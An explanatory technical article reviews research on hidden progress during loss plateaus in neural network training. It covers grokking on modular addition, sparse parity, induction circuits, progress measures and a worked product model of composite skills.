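# Detecting hidden progress toward composite skills during loss plateaus

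## What are composite skills, loss plateaus and progress measures?

On some tasks, the usual measures of a neural network's performance barely change for most of training, then quickly improve to near perfection. In a small literature dating from about 2022, researchers have looked inside networks during these plateaus for signs that learning is already under way.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe one such run in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training example right but kept failing on the unseen sums, so anyone who checked the test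 results after a few thousand passes through the data would have had good reason to stop the run. After around 10,000 passes, accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Two measures of the network's internals, which the researchers built to track its progress, had been improving well before that.

### The vocabulary of a training run

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples; lower is better. A training program repeats one operation, the gradient step, thousands or millions of times. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the program shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, so each step contains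 some sampling noise. The population gradient is the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution, which removes that noise. At intervals the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and most research on hidden progress analyzes these checkpoints after training ends.

Training loss is the loss on the examples used to compute the gradient steps, and test loss is the loss on held-out examples. A network can lower its training loss by memorizing individual answers, and only the test loss will show this.

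A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or digits). For each position in the sequence, it keeps a list of numbers called activations, which successive layers update. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position to another. For each position, it computes a weight for each of the others and copies information from those with a high weight.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a given quantity, such as the carry in a long addition, from a network's activations. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) follows the usual procedure. It trains a separate probe for every layer and token position on 10,000 held-out examples and keeps the best one at each position. It repeats this on a network with random weights to get a baseline, because even an untrained network preserves enough of its input for a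 probe to recover some information. A probe that beats the baseline shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this as one reason why probes alone do not explain a mechanism.

### Three composite skills

A composite skill works only when several component computations are all in place. Three examples return throughout the literature.

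In sparse parity, each input is a row of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the bits at k secret positions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) often uses n = 50 and k = 3, which allows 19,600 different triples. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so about twenty examples contain enough information to identify the right one, but finding it is hard. Suppose a learner has two of the three positions right. The third bit is −1 as often as +1, so the product of the two known bits matches the correct output exactly half of the time. More generally, if χ_S(x) is the product of the bits at the positions in a set S, the average of χ_S(x)·χ_S′(x) over random inputs is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they differ at all, so a nearly correct set predicts the output no better than chance. The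 network must respond strongly to all k bits and have a way to multiply them before its accuracy rises above 50%.

Addition modulo a prime is the task from the run above. Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it treats numbers as angles on a circle, much as one adds hours on a clock. The computation has these steps:

- The network turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a handful of frequencies w = 2πj/113 with j a whole number, and does the same for b.
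- It combines the two angles through the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
- It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder, and adds up the scores from all frequencies.

With a single wave, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. Adding waves of different frequencies widens this gap because they all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. The main network in the study used five frequencies. The circular encoding, the combination and the readout must all be present and work at the same frequencies.

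The last of the three skills is copying with an induction circuit. In the sequence A B C A B, the next token is C if the pattern repeats. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), transformers commonly make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries the information "preceded by B". The induction head then looks for a position where the preceding token matches the current token, B, finds C, and copies it into the prediction. (GPT-2, an early language model, has a variant that passes positions forward instead of tokens.) The circuit needs both heads, because the induction head relies on the previous-token head for the information it matches against, and that information goes unused without the induction head. *Understanding AI from the Inside*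 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports that early checkpoints of the models in the 2022 study predict from token frequencies and gain nothing from the earlier A B. The ability to copy then appears within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

### Flat loss on fresh data, and grokking

"Plateau" refers to two quite different situations. In one, the training program draws new examples at every step, so the network has no fixed set of answers to memorize, and training loss and test loss measure the same thing. Both are high during the plateau. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) gives a typical example, a shallow transformer that learns to output moving-window sums of its input. Its training and test results are so close that the paper plots only the training results.

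Grokking requires a limited training set. The network fits that set early, so its training loss is low, but its test loss stays high until it drops much later. The modular addition run is an example. Zhao defines grokking as test accuracy getting close to 100% long after training accuracy does, and he adds that the measured delay depends on the chosen threshold.

The supply of data can determine whether training shows a long plateau or grokking. Training on sparse parity with fresh examples, Barak and colleagues saw a long plateau in both training and test loss. With a fixed sample of moderate size and weight decay (a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step), they saw grokking. Very large samples closed the gap between training and test loss, and training failed with very small ones. A result from one setting therefore has to be checked before it is applied to the other. In grokking,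 a progress measure has to distinguish a general rule from a stored table of answers. With fresh data there is no stored table to rule out, and the question is why partial progress doesn't show in the loss.

Some cases fall in between. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) studies small networks trained on addition modulo 31, during a stretch in which they classify every training example correctly while the training loss stays above zero and varies by only 6 to 8%. Held-out accuracy reaches 90% during this stretch, so the networks are still learning, although the paper notes that people commonly take a flat training loss to mean that learning has stalled.

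The word "sudden" can also cause confusion because it describes two kinds of gain. One occurs during a single training run, as one network changes over time. The other appears when researchers compare finished models of increasing size and find that only the larger ones can do a task. These models are separate networks, and none of them necessarily changed abruptly. Barez and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for both. A progress measure, as used here, is taken from the state of one run, so it does not directly apply to comparisons across sizes.

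The choice of metric can also produce either kind of jump. Zhao gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. Its accuracy can stay at zero throughout if one wrong answer always remains slightly more likely. This explains some jumps in accuracy but not the plateaus discussed here, because such gradual gains in probability would lower the loss, which instead stays flat.

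### What counts as a progress measure

Barak and colleagues gave the term its formal definition. Let θ_t be the state of training at step t (the weights, and anything the optimiser stores between steps), and let t_c be the step at which the network has learned the task. A progress measure ρ is any function that turns the state into a single number and is predictive of the time to convergence, in the sense that ρ(θ_t) and the remaining time t_c − t are not statistically independent. Put simply, someone who knows ρ can make a better bet on how long the run still needs. (The paper words the condition as holding "conditioned on θ_t". That can hardly be meant literally, because the state already fixes the value of ρ.)

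This requirement is easy to meet, because only a memoryless process fails it. For example, a program that guesses triples of bits at random and forgets each guess needs 19,600 more guesses on average, whether it has just started or has already failed 10,000 times. Nothing about its state helps predict how many guesses remain. The requirement is still strong enough for Barak and colleagues' purpose, which was to refute the idea that networks learn parity by this kind of blind search.

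Defining a progress measure as anything that predicts the time left is too loose for forecasting, as their own counterexample shows. Suppose a program checks a fixed list of all 19,600 triples, one per step, and stops at the right one. The expected wait is about 9,800 steps at first. After 15,000 failures, at most 4,600 triples remain and the expected wait is about 2,300 steps. The step counter therefore predicts the time left and qualifies as a progress measure, although it contains no information about the secret bits. It would also rise in the same way if the labels were random and no triple on the list were correct.

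A useful progress measure should predict the time left in a plateau better than the step count alone, which already gives a passable forecast when runs with the same settings take similar times. It should also do so on new runs. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all demonstrations so far are retrospective. Researchers study the finished network, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

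A measure should also stay low when the network cannot learn the skill. The natural control is to train the same network on random labels. Barak and colleagues did this for weight movement, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and could tell real learning from training on noise. Weights change even when there is nothing to learn, so weight movement indicates progress only when it exceeds the level reached on random labels.

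Finally, the measure should track something the skill depends on. Nanda and colleagues describe progress measures as metrics that "precede and are causally linked to" the sudden change. Establishing a causal link takes an intervention rather than a correlation, since a quantity may rise alongside the skill only because both rise with training time. When they removed the five frequencies from the trained network, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing the other frequencies improved it slightly.

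None of these published definitions includes all three requirements. Barak and colleagues require a progress measure to predict the remaining time, but they don't require a causal link. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, which ties it to the mechanism but doesn't require it to predict the remaining time. The same quantity can therefore count as a progress measure under one paper's definition but not under another's.

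### The families of measures

The measures in use differ most in how much a researcher must know before computing them.

| Family | What the number expresses | What the researcher must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier and weight measures | Fourier gap: the margin by which the gradient signal on relevant inputs exceeds that on irrelevant ones. Weight movement: the largest change of any weight since the start | For the Fourier gap, which inputs are relevant. For weight movement, only the initial weights |
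| Restricted losses | The loss with only the parts of the final solution kept (restricted loss), or the training loss with those parts removed (excluded loss) | The algorithm of the finished network, including details such as its frequencies |
| Subtask losses | The loss on one component of the skill alone | How the task divides into components, and the correct output for each |
| Probes | How accurately a simple model reads an intermediate quantity from the activations | A list of candidate quantities, and their true values on a set of examples |
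| Component scores | How closely one part, such as an attention head, behaves like the part that the finished circuit needs | The circuit, or a good guess at it, and inputs that bring out its behaviour |

Weight movement requires the least prior knowledge to measure, but it isn't specific to any skill. When a network is learning several things at once, the largest change in any weight does not show which skill is developing. Restricted losses are specific to one mechanism, but someone must first reverse-engineer a network that has learned the skill. This is laborious but possible for small tasks with known answers, and impossible for a skill that no network has yet acquired, because there is no successful network to study.

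Some researchers have tried to avoid needing a known circuit. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues estimated the complexity of each attention head in a two-layer transformer from the shape of the loss around its weights. The curves for different types of head diverged over training, although nobody had specified the types beforehand, and they led the researchers to a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences. The estimates take a lot of compute and so far exist only for toy models.

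## Why can the loss stay flat while the parts of a skill improve?

A performance curve can stay flat during real learning because partial success scores the same as failure, or because the curve averages over many examples unrelated to the skill. Changing the metric or the test examples makes this progress visible. The parts of a skill may also lower the loss only in combination. Then even the right loss on the right examples barely moves, and the progress is visible only inside the network.

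### Metrics without partial credit

Suppose an answer is right only if all five of its steps are right, and each step is right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.03 to 0.59, but most of that gain comes after p reaches 0.7, when accuracy is still only 0.17.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this arithmetic to explain why large language models seem to acquire abilities that smaller ones completely lack. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, so if the loss falls smoothly as models get larger, that probability rises smoothly too. On a metric that requires L correct tokens in a row, the score is that probability raised to the power L, so a gradual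 improvement can look like a jump. Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets each of five digits right with probability 0.3 answers about one question in 400 correctly, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with size, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also reviewed abilities that other researchers had labelled as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of these appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, both of which are all-or-nothing.

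This is good evidence that scoring produced many of the reported jumps, but scoring doesn't account for all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the comparison on training checkpoints, using the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval. Even the probability of the correct choice, a continuous metric, improved only once the general pre-training loss fell below a certain value. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

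The metric argument also depends on a cross-entropy that falls steadily. In the five-step example, the cross-entropy per step drops from 0.69 to 0.11, so it has no plateau. In many training runs, however, the cross-entropy itself is flat. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences that show two labelled images and then repeat one of them without its label. The network has to output the missing label. For a long time the loss stayed near log 2 ≈ 0.69, the value for a network that gives each of the two labels a probability of one half. Then it fell almost to zero. All-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused this plateau, because the loss is a cross-entropy.

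### Averages over mixed data

An average can hide a sudden improvement in one of its components. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh data, and the loss on each of the answer's six digits dropped abruptly, at a different time for each digit. Most of these drops appeared as bumps in the loss averaged over all six digits. One drop, at around step 270, was not visible in the average because it overlapped with the end of another that had begun around step 150.

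In a language model the dilution can be far greater. If a skill matters for one token in 1,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.004. That is about 0.1% of an average loss of 3, and could easily disappear in the noise between batches. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) mentions a model by Michaud and colleagues in which a network learns many separate skills in order of how often they are needed in the data. Many small, abrupt drops at different times would add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth average is poor evidence that any particular skill develops smoothly.

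The remedy is to compute the loss only on the examples that need the skill, if someone can identify them. This doesn't help in sparse parity, where the loss is flat even though every example needs the same skill.

### Parts that lower the loss only together

In the addition examples, every digit is part of the output and has its own term in the loss. The parts of a composite skill, however, are steps inside the network, and only their joint result enters the loss, so the p⁵ arithmetic applies to the loss itself.

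Three numbers are enough to show the consequences. Let a, b and c be the strengths of three parts, with 0 for absent and 1 for finished, and let the loss be

L = (1 − abc)²/2.

Singh and colleagues used a version of this model in which each part is a list of numbers, and they extended it from an earlier two-part model by Jermyn and Shlegeris. The calculations are easiest under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each number changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. One unit of time corresponds to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. For a this gives

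da/dt = −∂L/∂a = bc(1 − abc).

The bracket is the remaining error, and it stays close to 1 throughout the plateau. The factor in front is the product of the other two parts. If b and c are both 0.1, a grows at only a hundredth of the speed it would have if they were finished. The equations for b and c have the same form, so three parts that start equal stay equal, and the model reduces to

da/dt = a²(1 − a³).

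While a is small, the bracket is nearly 1, and the time needed to get from a₀ to a₁ is close to 1/a₀ − 1/a₁. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore takes about 10 − 5 = 5 units. The exact solution gives the following course:

| Strength of each part | Time | Product abc | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.027 | 0.473 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
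| 0.7 | 8.9 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

All three parts double in the first 5.0 units, while the loss falls by only 1.4%. They reach 0.5 after 8.1 units and 0.9 only about 1.4 units later. The early loss is so flat partly because the parts grow slowly, since each one's gradient contains the other two. The loss also depends on the cube of their common value, so the growth that does occur barely lowers it.

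If b and c are fixed at 1 from the start and only a is trained, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a, with the solution a = 1 − 0.9e^(−t), and the loss is 0.405e^(−2t). There is no plateau, because the loss falls fastest at the beginning. a reaches 0.9 after 2.2 units instead of 9.5. At a = 0.1, the loss falls about 2,700 times as fast as it did when all three parts were weak. So a was slow to learn earlier because b and c were weak, not because a is hard to learn.

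Singh and colleagues use the term "clamping" for fixing a component at its finished value throughout training. In their version of the model, clamping c alone sped up learning but left an abrupt drop in the loss, while clamping both b and c produced a smooth exponential curve. They then clamped the parts of a real induction circuit.

### The saddle point and the length of the plateau

If a, b and c are all exactly zero, every gradient is zero and training never changes them. The loss there is 0.5, above its minimum of 0. Along the line where all three parts have the same value s, the loss is (1 − s³)²/2, which falls as s increases from zero and rises as s decreases from zero. This makes the starting point a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A run that starts with small weights starts near this saddle point, where the loss is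 almost flat.

The model stalls only when at least two parts are zero. If only a is zero, its gradient is bc, so it starts to grow immediately. If b and c are both zero, all three gradients are zero, however strong a is. When the parts are all positive but unequal, the weakest grows fastest because its gradient is the product of the two stronger ones.

The sign of the starting product matters too. With a = −0.1 and b = c = 0.1, gradient flow moves all three numbers toward zero, and they never move away from it. In actual training, sampling noise would probably push the run off this path eventually, but the strengths alone would not be enough to predict when.

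The number of parts changes the shape of the loss surface near zero. With two parts, the loss there is roughly 1/2 − ab, which curves downward in one direction, so the parts grow exponentially from the start. With three parts, as Singh and colleagues prove, all second derivatives at zero vanish, and early growth is slower than exponential. The table below gives the time that equal parts need to reach 0.5 from two starting values.

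| Parts that start small | Growth equation | From 0.1 to 0.5 | From 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | da/dt = 1 − a | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | da/dt = a(1 − a²) | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | da/dt = a²(1 − a³) | 8.1 | 98 |
| 4 | da/dt = a³(1 − a⁴) | 48 | 4,998 |

If each part starts ten times smaller, the length of the plateau hardly changes for a skill with one part, but it grows about twelve times as long with three parts and about a hundred times as long with four.

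The same pattern holds in deep nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study fully connected networks in which the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at normal size. They prove that the time to leave the first saddle doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. They tested this on networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted one constant at a single ε, and the resulting predictions closely matched the escape times at the other values of ε.

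The number of layers that start small sets the exponent in their result, while the total number of layers changes it only by a constant factor. If this carries over to skills, a network that already has some of the parts, perhaps from learning something else, should have a much shorter plateau than one that has to learn them all. The number of steps in a skill would then be a poor predictor of how long the plateau lasts.

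### What a measurement of one part would reveal

Someone measuring a during the run in the first table would see it double while the loss fell by 1.4%. They could also forecast when the transition would end, because 1/a falls by almost exactly 1 per unit of time during the plateau. Plotted against time, 1/a follows a straight line that, when extended, reaches zero near t = 10, about when the transition ends. At t = 5, the forecast is 5 more units of time, and the run reaches 0.9 after another 4.5.

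This works only because b and c are as strong as a. Suppose a again starts at 0.2, but b and c start at only 0.05. Then b and c take about 8.8 units to reach 0.5, compared with 3.1 if they had also started at 0.2. A researcher who measured only a would make the same forecast in both cases. To predict when a composite skill will appear, researchers need to know roughly how strong every part is, or at least the ones that lag.

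A subtask measure can also make a part seem to have a plateau of its own when it doesn't. Setting b and c to their fully learned values at each checkpoint gives a loss of (1 − a)²/2. Over the first 5 units this loss falls by 21%, from 0.405 to 0.32, so it is far more sensitive than the ordinary loss. It still bends sharply later, because a speeds up once b and c have grown. Singh and colleagues plotted this measure and a second one, based on the angle between a and its target, and both changed abruptly, which is why they call progress measures correlational. The measure tracks a correctly in a normal run, but only training with b and c held fixed shows that a has no plateau of its own.

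### How half-formed parts could first arise

All of this assumes that weak versions of the parts exist from the start. Nanda and colleagues address this assumption in a speculative appendix, where they propose that abrupt transitions are inherent to composition. They argue that each step of an algorithm is useful only if the other steps are present, while gradient descent needs a smooth path along which the loss falls. For example, if neither head of an induction circuit exists, there is no gradient towards building either one. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, so all the gradients grow together and learning accelerates.

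They consider three origins for the first rough parts. One is evolution in the biological sense, where a part is useful by itself at first, just as a light-sensitive membrane may have preceded the eye. Their experiments rule this out as a complete explanation. They trained a transformer to continue repeated stretches in otherwise random sequences, where the previous token never helps predict the next one. Neither head helps by itself on this task, yet the network learned the circuit.

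Another possible explanation is a random walk, in which noise moves the weights until two half-formed heads happen to fit together. Nanda and colleagues think this is insufficient because the circuit occupies a tiny region of the space of possible weights. In modular addition, their measures had also been improving long before the transition, which suggests that the circuit didn't form by chance.

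They favour the lottery-ticket idea, named after earlier work on small subnetworks that do well because of their initial weights. The idea is that a freshly initialised network contains faint pieces of many circuits, and gradient descent strengthens the pieces that help. For example, an induction head could make slight use of a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens, since that head's output includes a little of the previous token. The head would be more useful if, by chance, it attended slightly more to the previous token than to the others. In the product model, this amounts to starting at 0.1 instead of 0.

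The product model supports this hypothesis's claim that gradients accelerate, but "inherent" is too strong. A plateau of this kind requires at least two parts that start weak and barely lower the loss alone. If part a lowers the loss by itself and finishes developing before the others begin, the three-part problem becomes a two-part one, and the time from 0.1 to 0.5 drops from 8.1 units to 1.7. On ordinary text, where neighbouring words are related, a previous-token head probably lowers the loss somewhat by itself. Experiments on random sequences may therefore exaggerate how long an induction circuit takes to form relative to its difficulty.

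### Other theories of plateaus

From the 1990s onward, researchers traced plateaus to symmetry between hidden units, the intermediate elements of a network, according to *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (Yoshida and Okada, 2020). Two units with almost the same weights receive almost the same gradients, so they take a long time to separate, and until then the network performs as if it had one unit fewer. Plateaus seemed rare in practice when Yoshida and Okada wrote, but they suspected that some had gone unnoticed. In their two-unit model, shrinking the inputs made the plateau longer but also lowered the loss at which it occurred, which made it easy to miss.

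*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a second plateau in a similarly small model trained on 100 data points. When the labels contained noise, the training error flattened again after the early plateau, near the best solution and before the network began to overfit. A flat curve may therefore mean that the useful learning is already over.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its own actions earn, learning one task can delay learning another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses an agent that faces two situations, each with one correct action. The agent learns slowly in a situation where it almost never succeeds, because it gets almost no reward to learn from. The two situations also share a weight, so progress in one can lower performance in the other. The agent then masters one situation while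 its performance in the other falls toward zero, and a long plateau follows near a saddle point. When the researchers trained the same model directly on the correct actions, the saddle points and plateaus disappeared. The product model, by contrast, plateaus even under ordinary supervised training, where no agent chooses its own data, because its parts multiply.

Many recent theories describe all of training as a passage from saddle to saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how a network with small initial weights becomes a little more complex each time it leaves a saddle, while the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. Researchers have proved this for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, but the full course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem. Rawal and DeWeese cover only the first escape. They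 also find that in networks with a single output, several features of the target leave the first saddle together, so that mechanism doesn't produce a series of steps. For transformers, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* notes that existing proofs require strong assumptions, such as a simplified form of attention and initial weights that approach zero.

How long such a plateau lasts depends on whether the target has intermediate steps. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes results in which the largest jump on the "staircase" of successively learned components determines the duration. For example, when inputs are +1 or −1 and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network can learn x₁ first, because that already lowers the loss, and then add one bit at a time. If the target is only x₁x₂x₃, there are no intermediate steps, so the network must find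 all three bits in one jump.

That target is three-bit sparse parity, which Rawal and DeWeese's theorem does not cover. The theorem requires the correct output to correlate with individual inputs, so that a small network has a direction in which to grow. In parity with two or more secret bits, every such correlation is exactly zero.

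## What changes inside a network before it learns sparse parity?

While a network's accuracy on sparse parity is still at chance, its weights on the secret bits already move in a consistent direction, and its other weights mostly jitter. Barak and colleagues traced this movement to a small, systematic signal in the population gradient. This is surprising because parity seems to give a network nothing to learn from until it has the whole answer right.

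### Learning without partial credit

Because parities of different sets of bits never correlate, a guess with two of the three secret positions right scores the same as a guess with none. This limits all statistical query algorithms, which learn only from noisy averages over the data. Each average can correlate noticeably with only a few of the candidate sets, so finding the right one takes on the order of n^k queries. The limit applies to gradient descent when its gradients are noisy. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of linear equations, is not subject to it and needs only about n examples if all the labels are correct.

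The lack of partial credit depends on the input bits being fair coin flips. If every bit is instead +1 three quarters of the time, it averages 0.5. The output x₁x₂x₃ then averages +0.25 when x₁ is +1 and −0.25 when x₁ is −1, so the first bit alone helps predict the output, while an irrelevant bit does not. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that with randomly chosen biases, about n² examples suffice for any fixed number k of secret bits, compared with up to n^(k−1) for fair bits. Real data rarely consist of fair, independent bits, so sparse parity is close to a worst case for hidden progress.

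The loss may provide almost no guidance even when a network is halfway to the solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines the parity of all n bits in a tree of small arrays, each combining two values. No bad local minimum blocks the way to the solution, and a descending path leads out of a state that the paper calls "halfway" learned. But any such path has order at least n/2, so a small step along it barely lowers the loss.

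### Networks learn parity, and not by guessing

Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network designs. Most were two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, or single units with a zigzag or wave-shaped activation function (which turns a unit's weighted sum of inputs into its output). Another, the PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs. They varied the number of input bits (10, 20 or 30), the number of secret bits (2, 3 or 4), the batch size (1 to 1,024), the loss function and the distribution of the initial weights. In every combination, at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. A small transformer and two networks barely wide enough to represent the solution also learned the task, but only with batches of 16 or more.

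On small tasks, the number of training steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. This rules out a blind search over all subsets of the inputs, which would take on the order of 2^n steps (about a billion for n = 30), but not random guessing among subsets of size k. The number of those subsets grows only roughly as n^k, and there are 4,060 of them for n = 30 and k = 3.

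The distribution of finishing times is strong evidence that the network does not learn by guessing. If each step were an independent guess, a run would be more likely to finish on the first step than on any other. On the task with 50 bits and 3 secret ones, about 5,000 of a million guessing runs would finish within the first 100 steps. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished near the start, although some took very long.

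The paper also restarted training from the same initial weights with different random data. Runs that shared initial weights finished at similar times, so the weights affected the timing far more than the sampled examples did. The initial weights therefore contain much of the information about how long a run will take, but the paper does not report how well any single measure of them predicts that time.

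Barak and colleagues also varied the network's width, up to 3 million hidden units, with 1,000 runs per setting. Finishing time soon stopped improving as width grew. If each unit had searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many units should have finished about a thousand times sooner. The main benefit of very wide networks was fewer exceptionally long runs. These results apply to training on fresh data. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) shows that width does act as a parallel search when networks train on a fixed set of examples, because a wider network is more likely to contain units whose initial weights let them learn the secret bits from little data.

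To test whether the networks were carrying out something like Gaussian elimination, Barak and colleagues flipped labels at random. Flipping 49% of them shrinks every correlation with the label to 2% of its original size and makes elimination useless, but some networks still learned the secret bits.

### The signal in one unit's gradient

The simplest network in which the signal appears is a single ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its weights all start at 1, and the loss is −y·ŷ, where y is the correct output and ŷ is the unit's output. The more common hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·ŷ), has the same gradient as long as the output is close to zero, so −y·ŷ is a reasonable substitute for it early in training.

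The population gradient for weight i is

gᵢ = −average of y · xᵢ · H(x),

where H(x) is 1 if the inputs add up to more than zero and 0 otherwise. The factor H appears because a ReLU unit with a negative sum has a gradient of zero. What happens next depends on whether bit i is one of the secret bits:

- If it is, y already contains xᵢ, and the two cancel because xᵢ · xᵢ is always 1. The product y·xᵢ is then the parity of the other k − 1 secret bits.
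- If it isn't, y·xᵢ is the parity of k + 1 bits, namely the secret ones and bit i.

So each entry of the gradient measures how strongly H correlates with a parity of either k − 1 or k + 1 bits. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, because any function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of parities, just as a sound is a weighted sum of pure tones. A wrong guess carries no information because it is a single parity, and different parities never correlate. H, by contrast, is a mixture of many parities, and those over small sets of bits have larger coefficients than those over large sets.

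We can check this by counting in a case with five input bits, where the secret bits are 1 and 2. Of the 32 possible inputs, 16 have a positive sum. Over those 16, the table adds up y·x₁, which equals x₂, for the secret bit 1, and y·x₃, which equals x₁x₂x₃, for the irrelevant bit 3.

| Bits equal to −1 | Number of inputs | Total of x₂ | Total of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
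| 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| All with positive sum | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing by 32 and changing the sign gives a gradient of −0.1875 for each of the two secret bits and +0.0625 for each of the other three. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the weights on the secret bits grow and the others shrink a third as fast. One unit can't compute the parity, but its gradient is enough to identify the secret bits.

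Barak and colleagues do the general calculation with the majority function, which outputs +1 if most of its inputs are +1 and −1 otherwise. For an odd number of inputs, H = (majority + 1)/2. Majority's coefficients are known exactly, and with five inputs they are 0.375 for single bits and −0.125 for sets of three. Multiplying these by −1/2 gives the gradients above.

A function has a Fourier gap of γ at the secret set S if, in absolute value, the coefficient of every set made by removing one bit from S is at least γ larger than the coefficient of every set made by adding one. For majority, the larger coefficient is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the smaller one, so the relative contrast between secret and irrelevant bits grows with input length. Both coefficients shrink, however, and the gap is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2). If an estimate of the gradient is within γ/2 of the true value for every weight,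 its k largest entries correspond exactly to the secret bits. Sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so this accuracy takes about 1/γ² examples, or n^(k−1) apart from a logarithmic factor. Each additional secret bit multiplies the number of examples needed by about n.

With 51 inputs and 4 secret bits, for example, the gradient is about 0.0011 in size on the secret bits and 0.00007 on the others. On a single example, each entry of the gradient is −1, 0 or +1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over roughly 380,000 examples brings this noise down to the size of the signal on the secret bits. With batches of 32, that takes about 12,000 training steps.

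The calculation fails when k is odd. Majority's coefficients are zero for sets of even size, so a ReLU unit of this kind gets no signal when there are, for example, three secret bits. Adding a bias, a constant, to the unit's weighted sum breaks the symmetry and restores the signal. Barak and colleagues also found that biases were necessary in practice.

### Weight movement

In an ordinary training run, each batch gives a noisy estimate of the population gradient, and the weights add up these estimates step by step. Barak and colleagues model each weight as a random walk with a slight drift. After t steps, the drift has moved the weight by an amount proportional to t, and the noise by an amount proportional to √t. If the drift is 0.01 per step and the noise has size 1, the drift contributes 1 after 100 steps and the noise about 10. After 10,000 steps, both contribute about 100. After a million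 steps, the drift contributes 10,000 and the noise about 1,000.

The weight-movement measure relies on this reasoning. It takes the largest change among all the weights, so it doesn't require knowing the secret bits. But even if 50 weights only jitter randomly, the one that moves furthest will usually end up about 2.5 times the typical distance from its start. In the example, the drift would exceed this distance only after about 60,000 steps.

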